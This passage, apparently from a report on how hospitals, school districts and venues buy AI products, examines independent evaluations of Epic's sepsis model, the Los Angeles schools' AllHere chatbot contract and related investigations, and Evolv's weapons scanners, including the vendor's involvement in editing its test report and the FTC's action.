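Because untreated sepsis is dangerous, one correct alert in eight could be acceptable if an alert only sends a nurse to the bedside for two minutes. But staff who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention, as STAT reports doctors did with these alerts. Since the model misses two thirds of cases, the absence of an alert may also reassure staff about patients who are in danger.

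Epic objected to Michigan's choice of threshold, saying in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". But Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The area under the curve would have stayed at 0.63 because it covers all thresholds.

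### Alerts after doctors already suspected sepsis

The small number of useful alerts made some researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions. When doctors think a patient has sepsis, they order blood tests and antibiotics. The orders go into the record and the model uses some of them as inputs, so the score rises and the alert arrives after the doctors have acted.

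*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | Area under the curve | Cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
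| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. About 5% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a nurse picking patients at random would have been right about as often as the alerts. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

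However, early sepsis is hard for any model to predict, because the record contains less information at that stage. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, without doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Its drop was 0.09 and the Epic model's was 0.15, so perhaps three fifths of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of the task and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had done.

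The table also helps explain how a vendor and its critics can report such different numbers for one product. A figure of 0.87 would accurately describe this model, but a hospital could learn almost nothing from that number about whether the alerts come early enough to help.

Other hospitals got mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that in two county emergency departments in Houston, the model caught 14.7% of cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested it might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The Michigan result may therefore be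 too pessimistic for a small community hospital.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an area under the curve of 0.65, below the range Epic reported. Almost all of the variation between the results reflected real differences between hospitals rather than chance, so a buyer should not expect the average to apply to its own patients.

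### Epic's other replies

Epic's best argument concerned the definition of sepsis, which has no single test and several competing official definitions. Epic had trained the model to predict when doctors would submit bills for treating sepsis, according to Tech Brew (2021). Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins, and that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

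Results from elsewhere support both. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and got an area under the curve of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So Epic was probably honest in reporting how well its model predicted sepsis as recorded for billing. But hospitals buy a sepsis alert to treat patients earlier, and Singh's definition is better for that purpose.

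Epic also told Tech Brew that the Michigan study left out the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before they switch the model on. Such work is good practice, and the hospitals that told STAT about benefits had done it. The need for it also means that the free model was not ready to use. Many hospitals lack the staff to spend a year refining an algorithm, and they may not have expected this work.

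Finally, Epic replied that patients did better. It told Becker's in 2021 that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after they adopted the model. In 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic cited studies in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

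The 44% comes from the study by Cull and colleagues, which compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues criticise it for relying on billing codes. Alerts make staff look harder for sepsis, so staff also diagnose milder cases. If 100 patients get the diagnosis and 20 of them die, the odds of death are 20:80. If staff then add 50 mild cases who would have survived anyway, the odds fall to 20:130, a drop of 38%, although no lives have been saved. Some of the 44% may be a real benefit, but a before-and-after study of this kind can't separate that from the effect of diagnosing milder cases.

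The evidence on antibiotics is stronger. Researchers at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in the emergency department, and the 40-minute figure appears to come from it. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the trial as an answer to the Michigan study. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the trial tested the model together with the hospital's way of responding to it. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A mediocre model can probably help if a hospital organises a quick response to its alerts, but the Michigan study did not test this.

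### The new version

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard based on signs of infection and organ failure. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, although the standard came out in 2016, two years before that model's release.

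Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. At Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters.

Three teams published tests of the new version in 2026. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the model locally, and ran the old version silently alongside it. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new model without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model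 of Sepsis*). The table shows their results beside those of the 2021 study.

| Test | Version | Area under the curve | Cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Old | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Old | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues | New, locally tuned | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | New, locally trained | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
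| Tuttle and colleagues | New, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. It beat the old one at all four of Wong's sites, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. Andrew Wong and Singh worked on both this study and the critical one in 2021, which makes the good result more convincing. MetroHealth, the site with the highest score, also reached the top level of Epic's honor roll in 2026. Its low sepsis rate is a more likely reason for the score than its tie to Epic, because both versions have tended to do better where sepsis is rarer. But its place on the honor roll shows how hard it can be to find a large hospital that can test Epic's products and has no financial connection to the company.

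The rise from 0.63 to 0.89 overstates the improvement. The old version also scored up to 0.84 in the 2026 study, which used Sepsis-3 and included emergency patients who went home the same day, most of whom are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, those sent home the same day made up 68% of encounters, and the area under the curve was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

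Most of the model's alerts are still wrong. At MetroHealth, it had an area under the curve of 0.92, yet only one alert in five was correct, because fewer than 2% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Even a small error rate among the rest produces more false alarms than there are sepsis cases.

The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test, which helps to reveal severe infection. At Mass General Brigham, the area under the curve held up when only predictions made before culture and antibiotic orders were counted, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. Wong's hospitals were using the alerts at the time, so some alerts may have prompted orders that the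 researchers then counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not rise, which suggests this effect was small. The researchers could not test both versions with the alerts hidden from staff because the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

Tuttle and colleagues point out that most studies judge the model by whether a patient's highest score before sepsis was high enough, which ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. When they instead judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. Muting them for eight hours lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one.

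Epic was still right that the choice of sepsis definition can change how a model is judged. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues got areas under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions.

None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. The value of local training is also uncertain. The model at Tufts, which was not trained locally, had about the same area under the curve as the locally trained ones elsewhere, but nobody has compared the two at one hospital. Wong and colleagues note that several rival sepsis models have had better reported results than Epic's. One rival, from Bayesian Health, received FDA clearance in May 2026, according to STAT.

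### Who tests the model locally

The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, a health system in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts, so each hospital needs to test the model on its own records. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analyzed the 2023 hospital survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Roughly 660 of the 1,696 hospitals using such models reported no local test. The answers were self-reported and do not show how thorough the tests were.

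Local testing had become more common by 2024, but larger hospitals, urban hospitals, members of hospital systems and customers of the leading records vendor were still more likely to do it, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. Perhaps the vendor makes testing easier or its customers have more data analysts. Small independent hospitals have the least capacity to test a model, even though they also have the least reason to assume that results from a university hospital apply to their patients.

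Good evidence does not guarantee quick change either. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released its replacement.

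## AllHere and the Los Angeles schools: a chatbot sold through personal contacts

In June 2023 the Los Angeles school board, which runs the second-largest school district in the United States, approved a $6.2 million contract for an AI chatbot from AllHere, a small Boston company. Within about a year AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the district had switched the chatbot off. Unlike Epic, which could offer its sepsis model through software hospitals already used, AllHere had no existing route into the Los Angeles schools. It did employ a saleswoman, Debra Kerr, who had been friends with the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, for more than a decade. Federal agents have since searched both their homes. Prosecutors had charged neither of them when Carvalho resigned in June 2026, and he denies wrongdoing.

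### A seller the superintendent already knew

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former maths teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Before the chatbot, the company offered a text-messaging service for families whose children were missing school. In 2022 she hired Kerr as part-time "Chief Growth Officer" to sell to school districts, at $180,000 a year, according to WLRN's *South Florida ties to AllHere and ex-Miami schools chief revealed* (2026). Kerr and Carvalho had been friends since the 2000s, when Kerr was a lobbyist for the textbook company Pearson. Carvalho led the Miami-Dade County schools in Florida from 2008 until February 2022, when he took over the Los Angeles schools.

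Drug representatives start with a stranger and work up to something like friendship over many visits. AllHere hired someone who already had the friendship.

Other companies that Kerr worked for had also sold to both of Carvalho's districts. Creeks (2026) reports in *Venture Capital and Private Equity Dominate LAUSD Contracts* that Kerr was head of sales at Age of Learning when Miami-Dade began buying its products in 2016, and that Los Angeles committed $3.5 million to the same company in 2023. Keierleber and Moore (2026) report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that Kerr also consulted for Rethink Ed, which Miami-Dade hired in 2020 and Los Angeles about two years later. One innocent explanation is that a superintendent who liked a product in one district may well want it in the next. Creeks also wrote for a campaign group and used data from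 the Los Angeles teachers' union, which has its own dispute with outside contractors.

Kerr expected a commission on top of her salary, but the amount is unclear. Keierleber and Moore give her claim in AllHere's bankruptcy as $630,000, which the company disputed, while WLRN gives $1.3 million. The larger figure may cover several deals, since she also claimed commission on the Miami-Dade contract, according to a Fox News report carried by WHMI, a local radio station. However, WLRN links the figure only to Los Angeles.

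Even the smaller sum is about 10% of the Los Angeles contract, close to the 12.5% that one medical device representative earned on each sale. But he made many sales, while this single sale would have been worth three and a half years of Kerr's salary. Such a commission also rewards signing a contract, whether or not the product works.

### Miami-Dade's question about results

AllHere's first big customer was Carvalho's old district, Miami-Dade. The company bid for the contract in January 2022, a month before he left. The board awarded it in October 2022, under his successor, and Carvalho has said that he had nothing to do with the decision.

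The Miami-Dade school district was losing students to charter and private schools, and 29% of its students missed at least 18 days in the 2022-23 school year. It wanted software that would help teachers reach families in their own languages. The board voted seven to two to approve three years of AllHere's service for $1.89 million.

Lubby Navarro, one of the two who voted against, thought the board knew too little about what AllHere had achieved elsewhere. She said she wanted to know that the company had done this work in a city district as complex as Miami-Dade. The district's chief financial officer, Ron Steiger, replied that the selection committee had looked for the company that would best provide "human interaction" and could adapt to each community. When Navarro asked which other districts had worked with AllHere, he named Broward County, Los Angeles and New York City, which he described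 as among the largest and most complex in the country.

Steiger told the board who the customers were but not whether more children had come to school. The list was also weaker than it sounded, because Broward's contract had lasted seven months and cost $48,000, and the Los Angeles board did not approve its contract until eight months later. WLRN does not report what AllHere had done in New York or where Steiger got the list. He may have believed what he had been told.

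A reference from another buyer can be good evidence. If Broward had compared attendance at schools with and without the service, Miami-Dade could have learned a lot from one phone call. A bare list of customers shows only that others bought the product, and they may have done so because of an earlier list. In that case, the tenth customer adds no more evidence than the first. Creeks counts only about ten districts that ever signed with AllHere. Sellers can also supply references easily because they choose them and can leave out unhappy customers.

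Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly warns that a recommendation from a trusted colleague "doesn't mean you don't need to do your due diligence" (quoted in Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*).

Miami-Dade officials told WLRN that AllHere never produced a product there. In November 2024 the board barred the company from doing business with the district for three years.

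### From a calendar invitation to a contract

Carvalho's calendar for 21 October 2022, the month of the Miami-Dade vote, shows an hour set aside for Kerr and someone identified only as "SN". Kerr also sent an invitation for an hour-long "AllHere Meeting" at the Los Angeles district's headquarters on 18 January 2023, five months before the board voted on the contract. A former district employee gave both records to Keierleber and Moore.

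The invitation listed Smith-Griffin and several district staff. The staff named in the report worked in communications, marketing, partnerships and fundraising. None had a job title in technology or teaching, and Carvalho was not among them. Keierleber and Moore could not confirm that the meeting took place.

A meeting like this would not prove that anyone rigged the bidding. Companies often talk to public bodies before a competition opens, and the buyer may learn something useful about the market. The risk is that the buyer then writes requirements that happen to suit the company it talked to.

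Accounts differ on how AllHere won the contract. Kerr testified in the bankruptcy case that she had worked to help secure it. Her son Richard, a former AllHere account manager, said he had pitched the company to district leaders and that his mother "had a lot to do" with closing the deal. Carvalho has said he played no part in choosing AllHere, which won through the bidding that the law requires. These accounts could all be true, since Kerr could have won over the staff who ran the competition without Carvalho's help. Staff might also have favoured the company because they knew Kerr was Carvalho's friend, even if he never mentioned it.

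The bids and scores would help show how much the friendship mattered. If assessors with no connection to Kerr scored AllHere clearly above its rivals, it probably mattered little. Keierleber and Moore asked the district for these documents in September 2024. Seventeen months later, a paralegal wrote back to ask whether they still wanted the documents.

### Buying a chatbot that did not exist yet

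The two-year contract began on 1 July 2023, with options to extend it for three more years, according to *FBI Raid of L.A. Supe Carvalho’s Home, Office* (Peele, Márquez Rosales and Festerwald, 2026). AllHere was to build the district a chatbot called Ed, which would answer families' questions about grades and upcoming tests in many languages and eventually help improve learning and attendance.

Ed was custom-built, so there was no finished product to test and Los Angeles could not have seen good evidence that it worked. Ed was not yet on even the bottom rung of the evidence ladder. The same is true of any new system, and public bodies could never commission one if they insisted on seeing it work first. But the buyer then has to judge the builder. Los Angeles could have checked whether AllHere's text messages had reduced absences and whether the company had ever built an AI product of this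 size. Keierleber and Moore describe the company as having little or no experience of AI.

According to Creeks, the district gave two reasons for choosing AllHere: the company came closest to what the district had in mind for the chatbot, and it was already established in education technology. These reasons concern AllHere's promises and reputation, and calling the company established was fairly generous when its largest known contract was less than a year old. Los Angeles could have asked Miami-Dade what AllHere had delivered in the eight months since that vote, but it is not known whether it did.

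Some of AllHere's problems would have been hard to find. Prosecutors later accused Smith-Griffin of defrauding the company's investors of nearly $10 million. Investors can usually demand to see a company's accounts before they put money in, but if the charges are true, these investors were still deceived. A school district checking references would have had less information. Even so, a small first contract, with further payments only after pupils had used a working version, would have limited the district's loss without anyone having to detect fraud.

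Carvalho presented Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event attended by California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. The district had planned to start with the schools it ranked as its lowest-performing, whose pupils had the most to lose from a bad product. The district later said that a small number of schools had tried Ed, each with a sample of students and parents. That July, the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding anyone who had used it.

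Meanwhile, Carvalho and Smith-Griffin were promoting Ed together at education technology conferences. In April, less than a month after the launch event, Carvalho told educators and investors at a conference in San Diego, "He's going to talk to you in 100 different languages," and said Ed would fall in love with its users. The audience might have expected the head of a huge district to know whether the chatbot worked, but he could not have had results to report. If AllHere had survived, its next customers would presumably have heard that Los Angeles used Ed, just as Miami-Dade's board had heard about Los Angeles before there was a contract.

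Carvalho may have been sincere. White describes him as always willing to make big bets, and a superintendent like that might have bought an ambitious chatbot even from a company where he knew nobody. His enthusiasm also gave him a reputation to protect, which can make it harder to admit that a product is failing.

AllHere furloughed most of its staff in June 2024, and Smith-Griffin left. A former manager then alleged that the company had failed to protect students' private data in the rush to launch. The district had paid about $3 million by the time it shut Ed down. School officials have said the district received the services it paid for, but Keierleber and Moore found this hard to verify.

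### Former officials on the payroll

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Outsiders know how it sold its products mainly from the filings, which list the people who said the company owed them money. Kerr was the largest creditor. Several other creditors had worked for school districts or still did.

| Consultant | Connection to schools | Work for AllHere, as WLRN reports it |
|---|---|---|
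| Daisy Gonzalez-Diego | Carvalho's spokesperson in Miami-Dade for seven years | Advice to AllHere's managers and to senior leaders of the Los Angeles schools, from March 2024; her firm claims $30,500 |
| Tom Cerra | Lobbyist for the Miami-Dade schools | Marketing to Florida districts |
| Stanley Simon | Employed Richard Carranza, a former head of New York City's schools, as a subconsultant | Events for two New Jersey districts, from spring 2024, coordinated with Kerr; his firm claims nearly $35,000 |
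| Robert Runcie | Former superintendent of the Broward County schools | Unknown; his firm is among the creditors |

Former officials know how districts buy and whom to contact, and their old colleagues will probably talk to them. According to Creeks, AllHere's early investors recruited influential people in education to the company's board, including a former superintendent of the Chicago schools, to help it win contracts with large districts.

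The table is limited evidence that personal contacts won sales. Gonzalez-Diego and Simon started work after Los Angeles had signed, so they cannot have helped win that contract. Connections also did not always produce sales. "We didn't place them anywhere," Cerra told WLRN about his efforts in Florida. A study of successful sales alone would miss failures like his and make personal contacts look more effective than they are.

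Gonzalez-Diego's contract is also odd because AllHere was to pay her firm to advise both the company and its customer, the school district run by her former boss. If Ed ran into trouble, the district's leaders would be getting advice on it from someone with a financial interest in AllHere. She says AllHere never paid her firm.

### What investigators have alleged so far

Smith-Griffin is the only person charged. Authorities arrested her in November 2024 on charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and she pleaded not guilty the next month. The court postponed conferences in her case three times in 2025 so the two sides could work on a possible resolution. Keierleber and Moore found no activity in the court file between late September 2025 and March 2026. The charges concern what she told investors, not any deception or bribery of school officials.

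On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office, as well as a house in Florida that public records show belongs to Kerr (Chalkbeat, *FBI raids Los Angeles Superintendent Alberto Carvalho’s home, offices*, 2026). The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later. The sworn statements behind the warrants are sealed, and the government has not said publicly what it is investigating. *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) reports that people who read the warrant confirmed it related to AllHere. A grand jury also subpoenaed people in the Miami-Dade schools for records of a charitable foundation that Carvalho had overseen there.

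Carvalho's lawyers said in March that prosecutors had presented no evidence that he broke federal law. He resigned on 21 June. At that point neither he nor Kerr faced charges, according to Blume (2026), in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*.

The district's own inquiries have produced little that other buyers could use. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts to work out what had gone wrong and how to improve the bidding. He expected it to finish in about three months, but by March 2026 nobody had announced any findings. The district's inspector general also opened an investigation around July 2024, but the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. In September 2025 the board unanimously gave Carvalho a new four-year contract.

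### Travel, dinners and a form that officials fill in themselves

In August 2026 the district released a letter that the board's president had sent to Carvalho on 8 June, before he resigned. The board had been planning to vote on firing him. According to LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026), the president accused him in the letter of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinner events while the district was still choosing a supplier. The letter also listed two dozen payments, trips and gifts from 2022 to 2024 that he had allegedly failed to disclose, including consulting calls with education technology companies, travel paid for by the publisher Scholastic and a baseball ticket.

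His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job" and said that the trips were public, that he had often discussed them with the district's chief lawyer, and that he never intentionally hid income or gifts. They also said the district's investigation, released the day before the letters became public, had found no evidence that he broke federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor.

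The details of the AllHere trip remain uncertain. In June, EdSource (2026) relayed a Los Angeles Times report that AllHere had paid for Carvalho to visit the White House in 2023. The Times relied on people who had seen the letter. LAist, which obtained the letter, describes the AllHere trip as a visit to a conference and says a different vendor paid for trips to Washington. The date matters because a trip taken after June 2023 could not have influenced the original purchase, though it might have affected how patient the district was with AllHere afterwards.

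The research on doctors and surgeons suggests that small gifts can matter, so a few thousand dollars could influence a superintendent earning $440,000 a year, even if it seems unlikely that anyone would risk such a job for that amount. A superintendent, like a prescriber, is also spending someone else's money. If there were dinners during the bidding, as the board alleges, they would resemble ordinary drug promotion more than bribery. Their effect in this case is unknown and can't be determined from a single purchase with no comparison group.

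California requires public officials to report outside income, gifts and investments every year on Form 700. Open Payments relies on companies' reports, but Form 700 relies on the official who received the money, and there is no national database to check it against. The board raised the payments only after the FBI had searched Carvalho's office, by which time many were two to four years old. His lawyers argued in his defence that the board had had plenty of time to raise any concerns.

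Both of Carvalho's districts had faced questions about vendors before. In 2020, Miami-Dade's inspector general reviewed a $1.57 million donation that Carvalho had helped secure for the foundation from a company with a pending district contract. The inspector general found no breach of state or district ethics policies but found an appearance of impropriety. The money went to a charity rather than to Carvalho, which may be why no rule covered it.

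The previous case in Los Angeles began in 2013, when Apple and Pearson won a $30 million contract to supply 30,000 of the district's students with iPads and a new digital curriculum. This was the first phase of a plan that would have cost about $1 billion. Superintendent John Deasy halted the deal in August 2014 after complaints about possible conflicts of interest and bid manipulation by senior officials (Herold, 2014). Teachers had received too little training, and few classrooms used the devices much. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and closed the case without charges. Nine years after the iPad contract, Kerr was selling for AllHere, and the district was about to buy another ambitious product without first trying it on a small group of students.

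## Evolv weapons scanners: marketing claims, testing and enforcement

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells AI weapons scanners. Unlike the chatbot that Los Angeles bought before it existed, the scanner was a finished product with a good score from a test centre at a public university. But emails and drafts that came out later indicate that Evolv paid for the test, helped to design it and marked up the report. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused the company of deceiving customers about the scanner and the test. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

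### What Evolv promised

An ordinary metal detector reacts to keys and phones as well as guns, so visitors have to empty their pockets. Evolv's main product, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through. The company says its AI can tell the "signatures" of weapons from those of everyday things. Staff can adjust the scanner's sensitivity. A higher setting may catch more weapons but also sets off more alarms on harmless items.

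The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised its Express scanner as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. DataGuidance's *USA*, which summarises the complaint, also lists a claim that Express screened visitors ten times faster. The labour claim matters to schools. A Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for guards to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over the four years, the guards cost more than three times as much as the scanners.

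According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Evolv wins a few "iconic" customers in a city, then asks them for referrals to other venues, because decision-makers at different venues often know each other. It also keeps a list of target accounts and their decision-makers, much as drug companies keep lists of doctors. A stadium's referral may not help a school much, because students carry laptops and ring binders, which football fans rarely bring to a game. But by the time of the FTC's complaint, schools made up half of Evolv's business, with scanners in more than 800 of them across 40 states.

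### The stadium test

In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a Columbus Crew soccer match in Ohio. NCS4 publishes reports on such tests to help venues decide what to buy. Parts of the method were good. According to a March 2022 post by Evolv, the stadium's usual guards ran the scanners outdoors on a cold night with no special briefing, and NCS4 chose the three evaluators, including a retired Secret Service agent. The test covered 41 areas, and Express scored 2.84 out of 3 overall. Evolv's post called this "third party validation" from "a trusted, fully independent third party".

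NCS4 also produced a private report with the full results, which Evolv controlled. IPVM, a security-equipment trade publication, obtained it through a public records request. WCNC Charlotte, a television station, reported that NCS4 had released it by mistake.

The private report gave Express 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanner missed them in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). With so few tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but even at 25% the scanner would fall far short of detecting "all weapons". Express did much better on guns, detecting many types every time and very small pistols 92% of the time. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers", a comment that did not appear in the public version.

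A scanner can miss that many knives and still score 2.84 because the score is an average across 41 areas. IPVM found that knife detection counted for no more than whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. If all the areas count equally, a scanner with full marks in 40 of them and zero for knives would average 2.93.

### Evolv's part in the test

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents. A draft agreement named Evolv as the test's "sponsor" at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The NCS4 director in charge of the test took part in sponsorship discussions while the work was under way. The published report did not mention the agreement, the luncheons or the discussions.

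Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria. NCS4 sent it a template in July 2021, and Evolv wrote several versions, delivering the last one the day before the test. When NCS4 thought the list was too short, the same director suggested adding things that Evolv liked to show in its sales demonstrations. The criterion for knives set no minimum detection rate.

The report then went through at least 14 drafts. In one, an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". In others, the company removed the 1.3 score and changed a warning that umbrellas and similar items "will" cause false alerts to say that they "may". The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

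*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises similar accusations in the FTC's complaint, which alleged that Evolv helped to design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences, and disclosed none of this to customers.

Both organisations defended themselves. NCS4 said that Evolv had not edited the report directly, that the tracked changes were a way to collect feedback, and that the evaluators approved any change to their own comments. Its director, Stacey Hall, also wrote that such reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". Her description may be fair, but it contradicts Evolv's use of the word "validation".

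Evolv said that commenting on drafts was standard practice. It also said it had never asked for a score to change, which is hard to reconcile with its marketing chief's request. It did not dispute the private findings. It mainly argued that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint", and that prospective customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

The worry about attackers is reasonable, since someone planning a stabbing could use a list of the knives that get through. But Evolv could have published how often the scanner missed large knives without naming the types, as the BBC later did. A confidential report also helps only buyers who know to ask for it, and a superintendent who has signed the agreement presumably can't discuss the results with parents or with other districts that ask for a reference.

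### A stabbing in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, bought a $3.7 million Evolv scanner system for 13 schools in March 2022, the same month the public report came out. On 31 October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student several times. A source who had seen the security footage told the BBC that the attacker had walked through the scanners on the way in. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* gives the knife's length as more than nine inches, while the FTC gives it as seven.

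School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to the FTC's complaint. At that rate, guards would have to stop about half the students every morning. The district then replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors. It kept the Evolv scanners in the other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, all because someone had reported them.

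Brian Nolan, Utica's acting superintendent, told Education Week (2023) that the scanners might stop someone with a bomb or a rifle, but that a high school student's usual weapon is a knife. Evolv did not answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the knife test results. Utica would have learned little about knives, the main risk it faced, from even a completely honest report on guns at a stadium.

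### When a test counts as independent

A buyer can judge whether a test is independent by asking who controlled each stage of it.

| Question | What a buyer should look for | The stadium test |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A buyer or public body, or the seller if the report discloses the fee and the fee does not depend on the result | Evolv, without disclosure |
| Who designs it? | The tester, who sets pass marks in advance for the risks buyers face | Evolv drafted the criteria, with no pass mark for knives |
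| Who does the scoring? | People the seller did not choose | Evaluators whom NCS4 chose |
| Who may edit the report? | The tester alone; the seller may point out errors and publish a reply | Evolv proposed deletions over at least 14 drafts, and many went through |
| Who may see the full results? | Every buyer, without needing the seller's permission | People who signed Evolv's confidentiality agreement |

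A seller's payment for a test may matter less than its control over the test's design or publication. Industry sponsored nearly all of the registered trials of AI medical devices, but a seller's money does limited harm if the seller can neither shape the test nor suppress the result. A seller that controls publication can commission several tests and release only the best one. Control over design matters just as much, because an evaluator can score every item honestly and still produce a misleading average if the seller chose the items.

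A public body can take over test design without running every test itself. In October 2025 Thruvision, a British maker of walk-through scanners, announced results from a test method written by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a UK government body. According to the announcement, covered in *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025), the NPSA confirmed that Thruvision had followed the method and reported its results accurately.

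In a February 2024 press release, Evolv had also listed the NPSA among the testers that had found Express highly effective, but the BBC found that the NPSA does not do this type of testing, according to Silicon UK. The same release gave a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security as an example of recent "third party testing". Evolv later amended this claim because the department reviews existing evidence for the designation and does not run a new test, 21st Century Chronicle reports. Buyers could easily mistake either claim for independent evidence.

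### What the New York subway pilot found

New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams had promoted the company since 2022 and called the pilot his administration's "Sputnik moment", according to ArcaMax. In late August, before the police had published any figures, he called it "very impressive". The police released the results in October, in a four-sentence statement, after several requests from City & State (2024). The 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false positives.

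If each knife set off one alarm, the share of alarms that concerned a weapon was:

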